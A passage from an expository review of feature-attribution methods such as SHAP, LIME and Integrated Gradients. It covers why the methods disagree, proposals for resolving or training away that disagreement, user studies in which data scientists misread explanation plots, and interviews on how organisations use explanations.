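Every row is a correct calculation for the same model and input. Six rows rank x1 first and two rank x2 first, but choosing the majority ranking would be pointless because it depends on which methods the analyst included.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight methods, including all six that Krishna and colleagues compared, approximate the model with a simpler function near the input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use for this and in their loss function, which measures how far the approximation is from the model.

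For example, if the loss compares slopes, the best single slope for each feature is its average gradient over the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood shrinks to the input, this average is the plain gradient, (6, 4). If the neighbourhood consists of copies of the input with random noise added, the result is SmoothGrad. If it is the straight line from the baseline to the input, the result is (3.33, 1.33), the average slopes used to compute the Integrated Gradients scores.

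The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem that no method can be the best approximation in every neighbourhood. In the example, raising x2 from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.41. The plain gradient predicts a rise of 0.40, while the average slope along the line from the baseline predicts 0.13. If both features fall to zero, the output falls by 6, which the average slopes predict exactly, while the plain gradient predicts a fall of 14.

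A user should therefore first decide which inputs matter, then choose the method that matches the model most closely on those inputs. This is better advice than picking the newest method, but hard to follow if the user does not yet know what to ask.

Sarpong and Commey argue, more strictly, that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution (the rule for altering inputs). Otherwise it reflects differences in those choices. For instance, they would not expect plain gradients and KernelSHAP to agree, because the two compute different quantities.

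By this standard, much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues measured is not evidence of error. It is still a practical problem, because the people in both of their studies treated the methods as competing answers to the same question.

The principle is also slightly too broad. Integrated Gradients and single-baseline Shapley values take different paths from the baseline to the input, so applying the principle would mean discounting a difference between their scores. But the two methods give identical scores for any smooth GAM, so the difference between (3.33, 2.67) and (4, 2) shows that the example model contains an interaction. Agreement does not show that a model has no interactions, since both methods give (1/2, 1/2) for x1·x2 at (1, 1).

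Sarpong and Commey also cite the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that methods must disagree. But that theorem does not compare methods, and the table above is better evidence that reasonable methods will differ.

### Tracing a disagreement to its source

For practical use, they propose a check in four steps:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
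2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps have not explained it.

Suppose one analyst reports Shapley values of (4, 2) for the example model and another reports Integrated Gradients scores of (6, 8). Both explain the raw output and use a baseline of (0, 0), so the first two steps don't explain the disagreement. In the third step, the second analyst finds that her scores add up to 14 instead of 6 because she used only one integration step along the path. With more integration steps, her scores settle at (3.33, 2.67), and both analysts now rank x1 first. The remaining difference comes from how the methods divide the joint effect of x1 and x2.

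If the second analyst had instead reported Shapley values of (0, 4), the second step would have shown that her baseline was (1, 0). Neither analyst would need to correct anything, but they would have to decide which comparison they wanted.

This check is possible only if analysts record their choices. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a checklist of ten items that any study using attributions should report. The table lists them with one of their two worked examples, TreeSHAP applied to a credit-risk model.

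| Item to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| Model and the output explained | Gradient-boosted trees, probability of default |
| Features, and any processing of the scores for display | 14 columns of the dataset |
| Baseline or reference data | 1,000 reference cases from the training data |
| Value function or rule for altering inputs | Interventional |
| Path or sampling design | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
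| Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Completeness, symmetry, dummy and others |
| Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | Exact, so no sampling error |
| Result of a randomisation check | Scores change when the model is randomised |
| One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known weaknesses that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

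The example does not quite meet its own standard, because it reports a measure of faithfulness but none of stability. The claim of no sampling error is also too strong if the 1,000 reference cases are only part of the training data, because a different 1,000 could give slightly different scores. The other example, Integrated Gradients on an image classifier, reports both kinds of measure and an integration error below 1 per cent.

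Sarpong and Commey propose this list, but it is not an agreed standard. The first five items and the seventh are the most useful for understanding disagreements because they cover everything the four-step check compares. A reader could use a complete checklist to work out why two published attributions differ, but she would still have to decide which one answers her question.

### Training models to agree

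Another response is to change the model so that the methods disagree less. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, do this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = (1 − λ)·(prediction error) − λ·[ μ·s + (1 − μ)·r ]

In this formula, s is the Spearman correlation between two methods' scores for the same input, r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and μ sets the balance between them. The weight λ controls how much agreement counts, and λ = 0 is ordinary training. The paper prints the second part with a plus sign, but minimising that would reduce agreement. Training adjusts the network by following gradients, so both methods must be differentiable. The experiments used plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, and replaced the ranks with a smooth approximation.

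On Californian house prices, training with λ = 0.5 raised the pairwise rank agreement between these two methods from 87 to 96 per cent on new data. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, for example from 56 to 79 per cent for SmoothGrad and LIME. The training reduced accuracy only slightly, by less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity, and the networks still beat a linear model on all three datasets.

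Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the methods agreed only because their scores had become meaningless, by adding random features that could not help with prediction. On the electricity data, at least one of these appeared in LIME's top five for 11.8 per cent of cases after ordinary training and 9.1 per cent after training for agreement. For SmoothGrad on a bank's marketing data, the figure fell from 43.1 per cent to below 1 per cent. Training for agreement had therefore not made the scores meaningless, but the test does not show whether the methods divide credit correctly among useful features.

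The networks also became more like linear models as λ increased, which makes sense because gradient methods have fewer ways to differ when a model's gradient is the same everywhere. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear by penalising large weights instead, agreement barely improved. This is probably because Integrated Gradients can rank features differently from the plain gradient even for a perfectly linear model, as in the example of age and previous offences.

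Training a model so that attribution methods agree may be a reasonable trade-off for a bank building a new model, because the choice of method, and the arbitrary rules people use to make it, would matter less. It does not help with decisions that an existing model has already made, because retraining produces a different model. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that consensus can serve as a sanity check, but once training has rewarded agreement between methods, that agreement is little evidence that the methods are right. Their study did not test whether people make better judgements about models trained in this way.

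More recent proposals do not change the model. Some combine the scores of several methods, which works best when the methods measure the same thing. Averaging scores of (4, 2) and (6, 8) for two features gives (5, 5), a tie that neither method produced and that does not correspond to any particular comparison.

Others divide the data into regions where the features interact less, and explain each region separately. In the bike-rental data from the section on axioms, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. An analyst could separate working days from weekends and holidays, and compare each case only with others in its group. Within each group the model is closer to a GAM, so the results of methods that use the same baseline should differ less. The approach suits models with a few strong interactions. A model with many would need many regions, each with less data, and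 the explanations would no longer compare a case with the whole dataset.

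## Watching data scientists use the tools

Krishna and colleagues found that the data scientists they studied had trouble choosing between conflicting explanations. People can also make mistakes with a single explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted errors in a dataset and observed whether data scientists could find them using two popular tools.

### Six planted problems

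Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, who described common problems in their work. The researchers then built these problems into a task based on the Adult dataset of US census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. For example, analysts often fill in missing ages with the average age. To imitate this, the researchers changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average. Because the change affected only high earners, the model's predictions spiked at 38.

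Eleven data scientists explored the altered data in a notebook that also contained a trained model and one of the two tools. Six used a GAM and its plots from InterpretML, and five used SHAP to explain LightGBM, a model made of boosted decision trees. All received a printed tutorial and answered ten questions, six of them about the planted problems. A problem counted as found if the answer expressed any confusion, suspicion or need for more testing.

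| Problem | How the task included it | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age changed to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Changes in the data | Question about whether a model based on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate types of employer | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice, under two names | 3 |
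| Arbitrary bins | Weekly hours grouped into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Debugging | Request to improve the model using explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Most participants found two of the problems, but they could do so without spotting anything odd in a plot. Anyone can doubt a model from 1994 without looking at its explanations, and the eight people who passed the debugging question did so by recognising that 20 examples were not enough. The group had 44 chances to notice the other four problems and noticed them 11 times. Even so, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

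Results can differ with the participants and the data. Baghele (2021) repeated the task for a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, with ten participants at the bank ING and credit records instead of census data. Nine of the ten noticed the spike from the filled-in values, and one said they would remove the affected records and retrain the model. But only one person found the duplicate categories, one found the arbitrary bins and two found the redundant features, so these problems were hard to see in both studies.

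### Over-trust, misuse and misreading

Over-trust means believing a tool more than the evidence justifies. One SHAP user in the study by Kaur and colleagues reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Several others trusted the tools because they were popular, without fully understanding them.

Misuse means relying on an explanation for a purpose it cannot serve, such as confirming that the data are sound. The same SHAP user ran statistical tests, found that the results matched the SHAP scores for age, and concluded "All's good!" But the tests and the SHAP scores both reflected the altered ages, so their agreement could not reveal the error.

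Misreading means mistaking what a plot displays. The plots' axes covered different ranges, so a long bar in one plot could represent a smaller effect than a short bar in another. Many participants did not notice this and misjudged how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

These errors need different remedies. Fixing the axes would help people who compare bars drawn on different scales, but the SHAP user who tested the ages could have read every plot correctly and still missed the problem.

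Two participants, by contrast, used the tools too little. One of them grew sceptical after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores, and wanted to go back and check every earlier answer.

### A survey with scrambled explanations

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. Of the 100 people who saw GAM plots, 51 saw a scrambled version, as did 46 of the 97 who saw SHAP plots. The researchers scrambled the plots by rearranging the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

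Compared with people who saw the SHAP plots, people who saw the GAM plots answered factual questions about their plots more accurately, felt more confident and reported less mental effort. Scrambling did not affect accuracy, which is unsurprising because a question such as which feature ranks third can be answered from the plot alone.

In a harder test, people had to describe what the axes represented. The table gives the results for the score axis in plots that explain one prediction, one feature's effect or the whole model.

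| Description of the score axis | One prediction | One feature | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Not understood | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

The people in the last row often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true outcomes. Someone who does this could read a negative score for one feature as a prediction of low income. The third row is harder to interpret, because a person who wrote only "SHAP value" may have understood more than they wrote.

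Despite this, about two-thirds of people considered the model ready for use, while 18.3 per cent gave it a low rating for deployment and 14.2 per cent a neutral one. People who saw scrambled plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as everyone else. The features in this dataset are so familiar that people can explain almost any ranking of them. One person who was shown a scrambled SHAP plot wrote that it made "actual sense" for a married, white, college-educated person in full-time work to have a high income.

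The deployment ratings may reflect habit more than the explanations. Many participants based their ratings on intuition from earlier projects, and none faced the consequences of a bad model. However, the ING participants gave their model an average of only 2.85 out of 7, partly because its accuracy was too low, so this kind of task does not always produce high ratings.

More experienced people in the survey read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The paper also describes experience as "strongly" correlated with lower confidence in the explanations and the model, but the correlations were only −0.17 and −0.27.

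Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used random scores as a placebo in a study of 796 online workers, who were novices. Each worker looked at explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices and picked the model they thought would be more accurate. They were right 61.6 per cent of the time with SHAP and 54.8 per cent with random scores, so SHAP helped, but not much. The placebo group probably beat 50 per cent because the display also showed each model's error on the example.

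### Why the survey does not test SHAP alone

The two tools in the study by Kaur and colleagues explained different models. The researchers would have preferred to use the GAM for both, but computing its SHAP scores with the Python package took too long, so they used SHAP to explain a LightGBM model instead. The GAM (0.907) and the LightGBM model (0.904) were almost equally accurate, but the retraining experiments described earlier showed that equally accurate models can rely on different features.

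People may have done better with the GAM because its plots are clearer, because a sum of curves is easier to understand than hundreds of trees, or both. The survey therefore supports using a GAM with its own plots when the GAM is accurate enough. It doesn't show that Shapley values are harder to read than other scores for the same model.

### Predicting what a model will do

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME and SHAP on a single model, a neural network that sorts Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. The 46 participants had experience in machine learning or data science, but only 12 had used explanation methods before. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 because people in an early trial had relied on what they knew about features such as the crime rate instead of on the explanations.

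Participants studied three explained predictions, one for each price class, then had to say what the model would predict for two new homes. The model was wrong about both homes, so participants could not succeed just by working out the true price class. They were right in 20 of 48 attempts with LIME (42 per cent) and 15 of 44 with SHAP (34 per cent). Random guessing would be right a third of the time. SHAP users often identified the home's true class instead of the model's prediction, so they had learned something about the homes but not where the model goes wrong.

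Some SHAP users also took long bars to mean large effects, but the software stretched the bars to fill the plot even when every feature had a small effect. LIME's ranges for a feature, such as F1 between 0.26 and 0.36, confused users because they differed between homes in the same class without explanation.

The participants then saw explanations for homes that the model had misclassified and for similar homes that it had classified differently. Correct predictions rose to 31 of 48 with LIME and 23 of 44 with SHAP. The new examples probably helped, but the participants were answering the same questions about the same two homes, so part of the gain could have come from practice.

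### Charts that make thinking optional

The 2020 study found that people made errors but did not establish why. Kaur, Adar and colleagues argued in *Sensible AI* (2022) that people's identity, their social context and cues in their surroundings shape what they understand from an explanation. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues then tested a more specific idea in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). The idea, bounded rationality, is that people have limited time and attention, so they stop looking once an answer seems good enough. A clear chart might encourage them to stop too early.

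The researchers randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and asked each person five multiple-choice questions about the altered census data. Two groups received ready-made plots from a GAM or SHAP. Two used interactive dashboards from Microsoft or Google that let them change a person's details and see the new prediction. The control group had a trained model but no ready-made plots.

| Group | Correct answers | Time on the questions (minutes) | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
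|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM plots | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Microsoft dashboard | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Google dashboard | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The control group got about three of the five questions right, and the four groups with tools got about two. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two of them as correct, so random guessing would score 40 per cent, or two questions out of five. People with plots or dashboards did hardly better than that. They often picked a wrong answer that seemed obvious from the chart.

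The control group had some access to explanations. Its notebook included code for ranking the features and a link to an explanation tool, and one of its hints contained a plot that the other groups saw straight away. The experiment therefore compares receiving charts at once with having to seek them out. The control group also read more documentation and wrote more code, which probably taught them about the data. Their model differed from those in the other groups too, though this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in time.

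Experienced people also settled for good-enough answers, although they were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that the chart suggested. People who answered more accurately tended to be less confident (a correlation of −0.25). In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people who were more confident that they understood the plots tended to read them more accurately (0.49). The two results are compatible because reading a bar correctly is easier than drawing the right conclusion about the model from it.

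### Experts and novices

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists think aloud while using SHAP on passenger records from the Titanic. Novices treated the SHAP plots as the truth about the data and returned to them before each answer. Experts began with their own hypotheses, looked closely at one plot and skimmed the rest. Some ignored SHAP and wrote their own code.

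Novices answered 80.9 per cent of ten questions correctly and experts 74.2 per cent. The gap is less than one question and, with so few participants, could easily be due to chance, but the scores give no evidence that expertise protects people from mistakes with SHAP. Several experts blamed SHAP for faults that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly told them apart. A developer who makes this mistake might discard the explanation instead of fixing the fault it had exposed.

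The novices also made mistakes. One remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and judged a new case consistent with that. Another read the plots as showing that women were more likely to survive, which matches what happened on the Titanic.

Scores were much higher here than in the 2024 experiment, but these participants answered different questions and worked through a tutorial with a researcher present, in sessions that averaged 68 minutes.

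### An hour in a notebook and a week at work

The main advantage of a short task is that the researchers know what is wrong with the data, so they can count errors that might go unnoticed in a real project. Because they gave all participants the same data and assigned the tools at random, they can also conclude that ready-made charts caused people to spend less time. People probably misunderstand axes in their daily work too, because the same software draws the same plots there.

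Such tasks cannot show how often these errors survive in finished models. Baghele points out that getting to know a dataset and debugging a model take days or even weeks. At work, a data scientist may know how a colleague filled in the missing ages, or can ask. Most participants in these studies received a fixed payment, while a bank's employees have reason to worry about a faulty credit model. These differences suggest that people do better at work than in the studies. But deadlines and routine could make them less careful, and they might scrutinise a familiar tool less than a new one, so the studies may overestimate or underestimate how often people make these errors at work.

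Recruitment is also a growing problem. Naqvi and colleagues had to abandon their first round of participants. Interviews showed that most of them knew far less than their scores on an AI literacy test suggested, and that they were using generative AI during the study. Researchers who run an online survey without interviews could miss this and measure a chatbot's ability to read SHAP plots instead of the participants' ability.

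### What reduces misreading

Everyone in the 2020 study had access to a short tutorial, but few could describe the score axis afterwards. In the 2026 study, novices spent a larger share of their time on the tutorial than experts did and scored slightly higher. Neither study randomly assigned people to training, so the effect of a longer course is unknown.

Interactive features did not help in the 2024 experiment, where people found the dashboards tiring. A chatbot that answers questions about an explanation might take less effort to use. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) tested such a chatbot with people who were not AI experts. After one group discussed SHAP explanations with it, their average accuracy on a test of understanding rose from 48 to 60 per cent.

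*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with fixed written guidance. The 42 participants, whose jobs involved business decisions, predicted bicycle rentals with the help of a GAM and its plots. The researchers had deliberately given the GAM too little data, so it had visible errors, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. Participants practised on 16 cases with one kind of help, then predicted new cases without any.

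Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They answered 48 per cent of questions about the model correctly and identified its weak spots 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 and 17 per cent for guessing. The chatbot group did no better than the group with written guidance, but participants made only modest use of either, and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Every participant had some help available, so the experiment couldn't test whether the written guidance was useful.

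A more promising approach is to tell people what an explanation cannot show. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine lay people, who usually understood what an explanation contained. When they wanted something it did not contain, they often made up an answer without realising it. For example, a person may conclude from a negative score that raising the feature's value would improve the outcome. Giving people more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct such beliefs.

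Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells the user why the current explanation does not support the conclusion, then provides one that can answer the question. For the negative score, this could be a curve of how the prediction changes as that feature varies. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions drawn from feature attributions and from curves of this kind. Data scientists may be harder to correct, especially if they are as confident in their understanding of the plots as the participants in the 2020 study were.

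## Interviews and case reports from organisations

In the experiments with data scientists, researchers chose the data, the model and the tool, whereas people at work choose these themselves and have to satisfy colleagues, auditors and clients. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* to find out who used explanations of individual predictions, and why.

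About 20 of the interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so came from about 20 organisations and described how those organisations used explanations. Roughly half of these 30 were research scientists or engineers, and a third were executives. The rest were professors who had advised companies.

### Four needs and one main recipient

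Most of the data scientists without explanation tools wanted help with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. One had 60 features and suspected that five might work as well. The same person asked how to divide credit between correlated features, which interventional and conditional Shapley values do differently.

Several organisations also wanted to monitor models after launch. One could measure how far each feature had drifted from the training data, but could not tell whether the drifting features affected the predictions. Companies whose models affect customers wanted transparency so that they could explain an underwriting decision or respond to a complaint. Financial firms needed to audit their models internally, and wanted to check whether a small change in an input could cause an unexpectedly large change in the output.

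In organisations that already used explanations, the engineers and researchers who built the models usually received them. The next most common recipients were experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The main finding was that organisations used explanations mostly to check models before launch and hardly ever to inform the people affected by the models. Some executives promoted explanations because the company's AI principles called for them, and providing an explanation then sometimes became a formality.

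Bhatt and colleagues list six uses of feature attribution:

| What the model assessed | Who received the attributions | How the organisation judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Insurance risk | Risk analysts | Completeness |
| Malicious reviews | Content moderators | Completeness |
| Cash distribution | Engineers | Sensitivity |
| Smiles in video | Engineers | Faithfulness |
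| Sentiment of posts | Quality-assurance engineers | Size of the change to the text |

The middle column lists no borrowers, policyholders or reviewers. The paper defines an end user as anyone who consumes a model's output or bases a decision on it, which would include loan officers. Its claim that end users do not see explanations is therefore true only of the people affected by the decisions.

The last column provides only limited reassurance because Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness by design. Checking for completeness can reveal a faulty calculation but not a badly chosen baseline.

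### Shapley values at a credit-risk company

One of the companies, which the paper calls Organisation A, helps financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. The process has five steps:

1. The institution's data scientists train a model until it is accurate enough.
2. Risk analysts put it through stress tests.
3. Loan officers and other decision-makers check the model's outputs and decide whether to override them.
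4. Organisation A computes Shapley values for the predictions.
5. Before launch, the risk analysts review these values to see whether the model uses the features that a person would use.

The loan officers do their check before the Shapley values are computed, so the values cannot influence it. Officers and customer support staff both have access to the values, and support staff can use them to tell a customer what went into a decision. Staff see the values as the signed percentages described earlier, which can make a small difference from the baseline seem decisive. The company does not show the values to borrowers but hopes to eventually.

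Organisation A had also tried LIME, but rejected its explanations because they were unexpected and did not match human intuition. Bhatt and colleagues connect this with research on LIME's random sampling, which is a plausible cause. But an unexpected explanation can be correct, and the company did not establish which method described the model better.

The company also uses Integrated Gradients to show content moderators which word contributed most to a model flagging a review as malicious. This is an easier case because moderators can read the whole review and judge it themselves, so a wrong highlight wastes only a few seconds.

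### Heatmaps for 100 million frames

Organisation B detects facial expressions in videos of people driving. Its engineers used gradient-based heatmaps to see which part of the image a model relied on. For a smile, they expected the heatmap to highlight the mouth. This worked well on very small datasets, where the engineers could find the videos in which the model had wrongly detected a smile and see why.

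They could also review the heatmaps for one video in sequence, but the company had 100 million frames. At one second per heatmap, an engineer would need more than three years without a break to view them all. Averaging the heatmaps, as Organisation A planned to do with its Shapley values, would be quicker, but the company's vice president of AI considered the result close to meaningless.

In a table of loan applications, the income column holds income for every applicant, so its average score has a clear meaning. But a given pixel may show one driver's mouth and another driver's hand, so an average over millions of frames would mostly show where faces tend to be. The company considered grouping similar heatmaps, but people would still have had to label each group. Another possibility would be to locate the mouth, cheeks and eyes in every frame automatically and add up the scores within each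 region, since a region means the same thing in every frame.

The heatmaps did expose one serious fault. The company had trained a smile detector and a cheek-raise detector on the same videos, with different labels, and the heatmaps showed that the cheek-raise detector relied on the mouth. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, so the mouth was a good enough clue in the training data. Relying on the mouth was acceptable in the smile detector, but it makes the cheek-raise detector likely to fail when someone raises their cheeks without smiling.

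The engineers could recognise this fault because they knew where the cheeks were. In a credit model, it is rarely so obvious which features should matter. To address the fault, the company split drowsiness detection into smaller tasks. It trains one complex model to detect closed eyes, another to detect yawns and so on, then combines their outputs in a simple model. People can read this final model, but each of the complex models could still rely on the wrong features.

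### Why the people affected did not see attributions

The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. Attributions often differed from what experts believed, so some organisations had a person check each explanation before anyone else saw it. Models also pick up correlations with no causal basis, so an accurate attribution can give a customer a reason that makes no sense. Many organisations would have preferred causal explanations, which one chief scientist called the "holy grail". Three mentioned privacy, because outsiders can use explanations to learn about the model or its training data.

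Some of the technical obstacles concern other kinds of explanation, so they are not reasons to withhold Shapley values. One organisation wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their insurance premiums, but the calculation was too slow. When it finished, it often picked out the same few unusual drivers for everybody.

Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no systematic way to decide why they wanted an explanation. They recommend identifying who will receive it, asking those people what they need, and establishing how they will use it. This seems the most useful of their recommendations, because the answers can rule out attribution. For example, an applicant who has been refused a loan and still wants to get it needs to know which changes would reverse the decision, and the proofs discussed earlier show that she cannot reliably infer this from Shapley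 values.

### Expert intuition as the standard

Organisations generally treated the judgement of domain experts as the ground truth for explanations. For many, success meant matching what an expert would have said as closely as possible. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, reports that comparison with expert knowledge was still the most common form of evaluation, at 44 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for user studies.

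An expert knows about loans or faces, while an attribution describes a model. If the two disagree, the model may be relying on something it should not, the attribution may misdescribe the model, or the expert may be wrong. The model was at fault in the case of the cheek-raise detector, but nobody established the cause of the disagreement over LIME's output at the credit-risk company. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) quotes a consultant who collected his clients' beliefs about what mattered in their business. He expected most of these beliefs to be true, but called the rest "superstition".

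Agreement between a heatmap and what a person expects is also hard to interpret. A method that outlines whatever is in the picture will highlight a driver's mouth whether or not the model uses it, and some of the methods in the randomisation tests behaved similarly. One company interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues found that image models that were harder to fool also had more convincing heatmaps. This may be a real benefit of making models robust, but the heatmaps were convincing only in the sense that the highlighted areas looked relevant to a person.

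The standard becomes weaker still if an organisation uses it to choose a method. Suppose a model is faulty and each method has a 30 per cent chance of producing a sensible-looking explanation that hides the fault. An organisation that tries three unrelated methods has a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one such explanation. If it keeps the method that experts like best, their approval is no longer good evidence that the model is sound.

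An attribution that surprises an expert is still a good reason to test the model. At another of the companies, which moderates online posts, engineers run such tests by ranking the words in a misclassified post by their gradients, then altering the top words until the classification changes. If altering two words is enough, the model depends on those words, even if an expert would not expect it to.

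### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 people, most of them data scientists, at 20 companies and found that explaining a model often meant negotiating with other people in the organisation. They distinguish three roles. Builders develop the model. Breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for faults in it. Consumers, such as doctors or bank representatives, use its output.

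In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors begin negotiating before there is a model to explain. Together they write a document that explains each feature, how it was constructed and why using it is not a legal risk. A data engineer at a bank said that designing features with the compliance team made it easier to win the team's trust later.

Negotiation also determined what consumers saw. A data scientist in healthcare found that a list of the model's top ten features did not help doctors at all. The doctors named five things they always look at and said these had to accompany each prediction. A display like this is more likely to be used, but it no longer summarises the model faithfully, because it would not show the doctors if the model relied mainly on a feature outside those five.

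At banks, sales representatives were often more curious than customers about a loan refusal. They had a strong interest in granting loans, so they wanted explanations that suggested how to turn a refusal into an approval. Running the model again with a smaller loan or a higher income would help them more than a ranking of features by Shapley value, but it would also make it easier to adjust applications until they passed.

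Many interviewees had tried LIME or SHAP and were generally uneasy about both. One said that LIME's results varied greatly with the random seed and the choice of features. He found SHAP more consistent, but still not good enough. Another approach was to build models with guarantees that hold for every applicant, for example that a higher test score never lowers the prediction. An attribution for a single prediction cannot provide such a guarantee.

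Explanations also affected how much people trusted the model builders. One data scientist spent years giving plots and other information to his company's audit, legal and compliance staff. As they came to trust him, his team gained more freedom in its choice of models and faced less demanding monitoring. In the survey by Kaur and co-workers, data scientists who saw scrambled explanations were about as willing to deploy the model as those who saw real ones. A persuasive plot is therefore a poor reason to monitor a model less, although this team may have deserved its lighter treatment. A few of Hong and colleagues' interviewees implied that having an explanation reassured others, whatever it contained.

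### Explanations for technical staff and for everyone else

Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. The data scientists used SHAP and LIME to explain models to technical and legal colleagues but had no standard method for explaining them to end users. The paper's overview of interviewees' practices lists "no standard practices" for eight of the 14, although two of those eight mentioned SHAP elsewhere in their interviews.

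The most common difficulty, reported by ten of the 14, was explaining models to people without technical training. Seven complained that there was no standard approach, so each project had to find its own. Some companies built custom dashboards for different audiences, but people who did not know SHAP or LIME could still struggle with the results.

The interviewees also described drawbacks. Nine mentioned security or privacy. One gave the example of a model that detects fraudulent car insurance claims. If the insurer explained in detail why a claim looked fraudulent, the next fraudster could avoid those signs. Seven said that making a model explainable could reduce its accuracy. Replacing a complex model with a simpler one can have this effect, but attribution leaves the model unchanged. Even replacement need not reduce accuracy much, as with the bike-rental data. Attribution does take computing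 time, and six interviewees mentioned slower speed or greater use of resources.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). The interviewees worked on language applications such as matching CVs to jobs, detecting hate speech and processing insurance claims. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient methods. The paper also reports that all 15 had used a method of the same kind as SHAP and LIME. That figure may come from adding eight and seven, which would count anyone who used both methods twice.

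Eleven of the 15 interviewees (73 per cent) did not consider their methods sufficient for their purposes. The 15 included academics as well as practitioners. The paper's table lists ten people from industry, but its section on limitations gives the number as nine. Depending on which count is right, at least five or six practitioners must have been dissatisfied, even if all the academics were. People used the methods despite their dissatisfaction. One interviewee had found them helpful for understanding why a model accepted or rejected insurance claims.

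Interviewees wanted explanations that were faithful to the model and easy to understand, but they struggled to tell whether an explanation was good. They had no agreed measures of quality and few datasets in which people had marked the words that ought to matter. Such datasets would make expert intuition easier to measure but, like that intuition, would be a flawed standard, because a model can reach the right answer from the wrong words. One engineer had to interpret explanations of predictions about medical texts without the medical knowledge to judge them.

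Some also said that the usual methods were not feasible for large language models. That is a fair complaint about slow methods such as KernelSHAP, but it doesn't hold in general for the gradient methods described earlier. The interviews ended in September 2024, so they are little evidence of how companies explain the language models they use now.

### Engineers who wanted to know where to look

In factories, the people who use a model's predictions are experts in the process but usually not in machine learning. For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić (2026) interviewed four engineers at the chip manufacturer Infineon about models that predict properties of a chip, such as the thickness of a thin film, from a machine's sensor data. The models are meant to reduce the number of physical measurements staff need.

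None of the four asked for attribution scores. The two engineers who run the process wanted to know what had gone wrong, where to look for the fault, and whether the system had detected that someone had serviced a machine or changed a recipe. The two who develop new processes wanted to know how certain a prediction was and what would happen if they changed certain settings.

An engineer cannot answer any of these questions directly from a list of Shapley values. The values might show that a pressure reading lowered the predicted thickness, but the engineer would still have to work out whether the pressure was really wrong, the sensor was faulty or the model had learned a misleading correlation. To answer the question about changing settings, the engineer would need to run the model with the new values. Predicting what the machine will do also requires a model that has captured cause and effect.

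None of the engineers asked for attributions, but this is weak evidence that none would want them. They hardly used AI in their daily work, and the interviewers did not show them an attribution or ask about one. The interview took about 15 minutes and had 15 questions, including some about age, education and job title.

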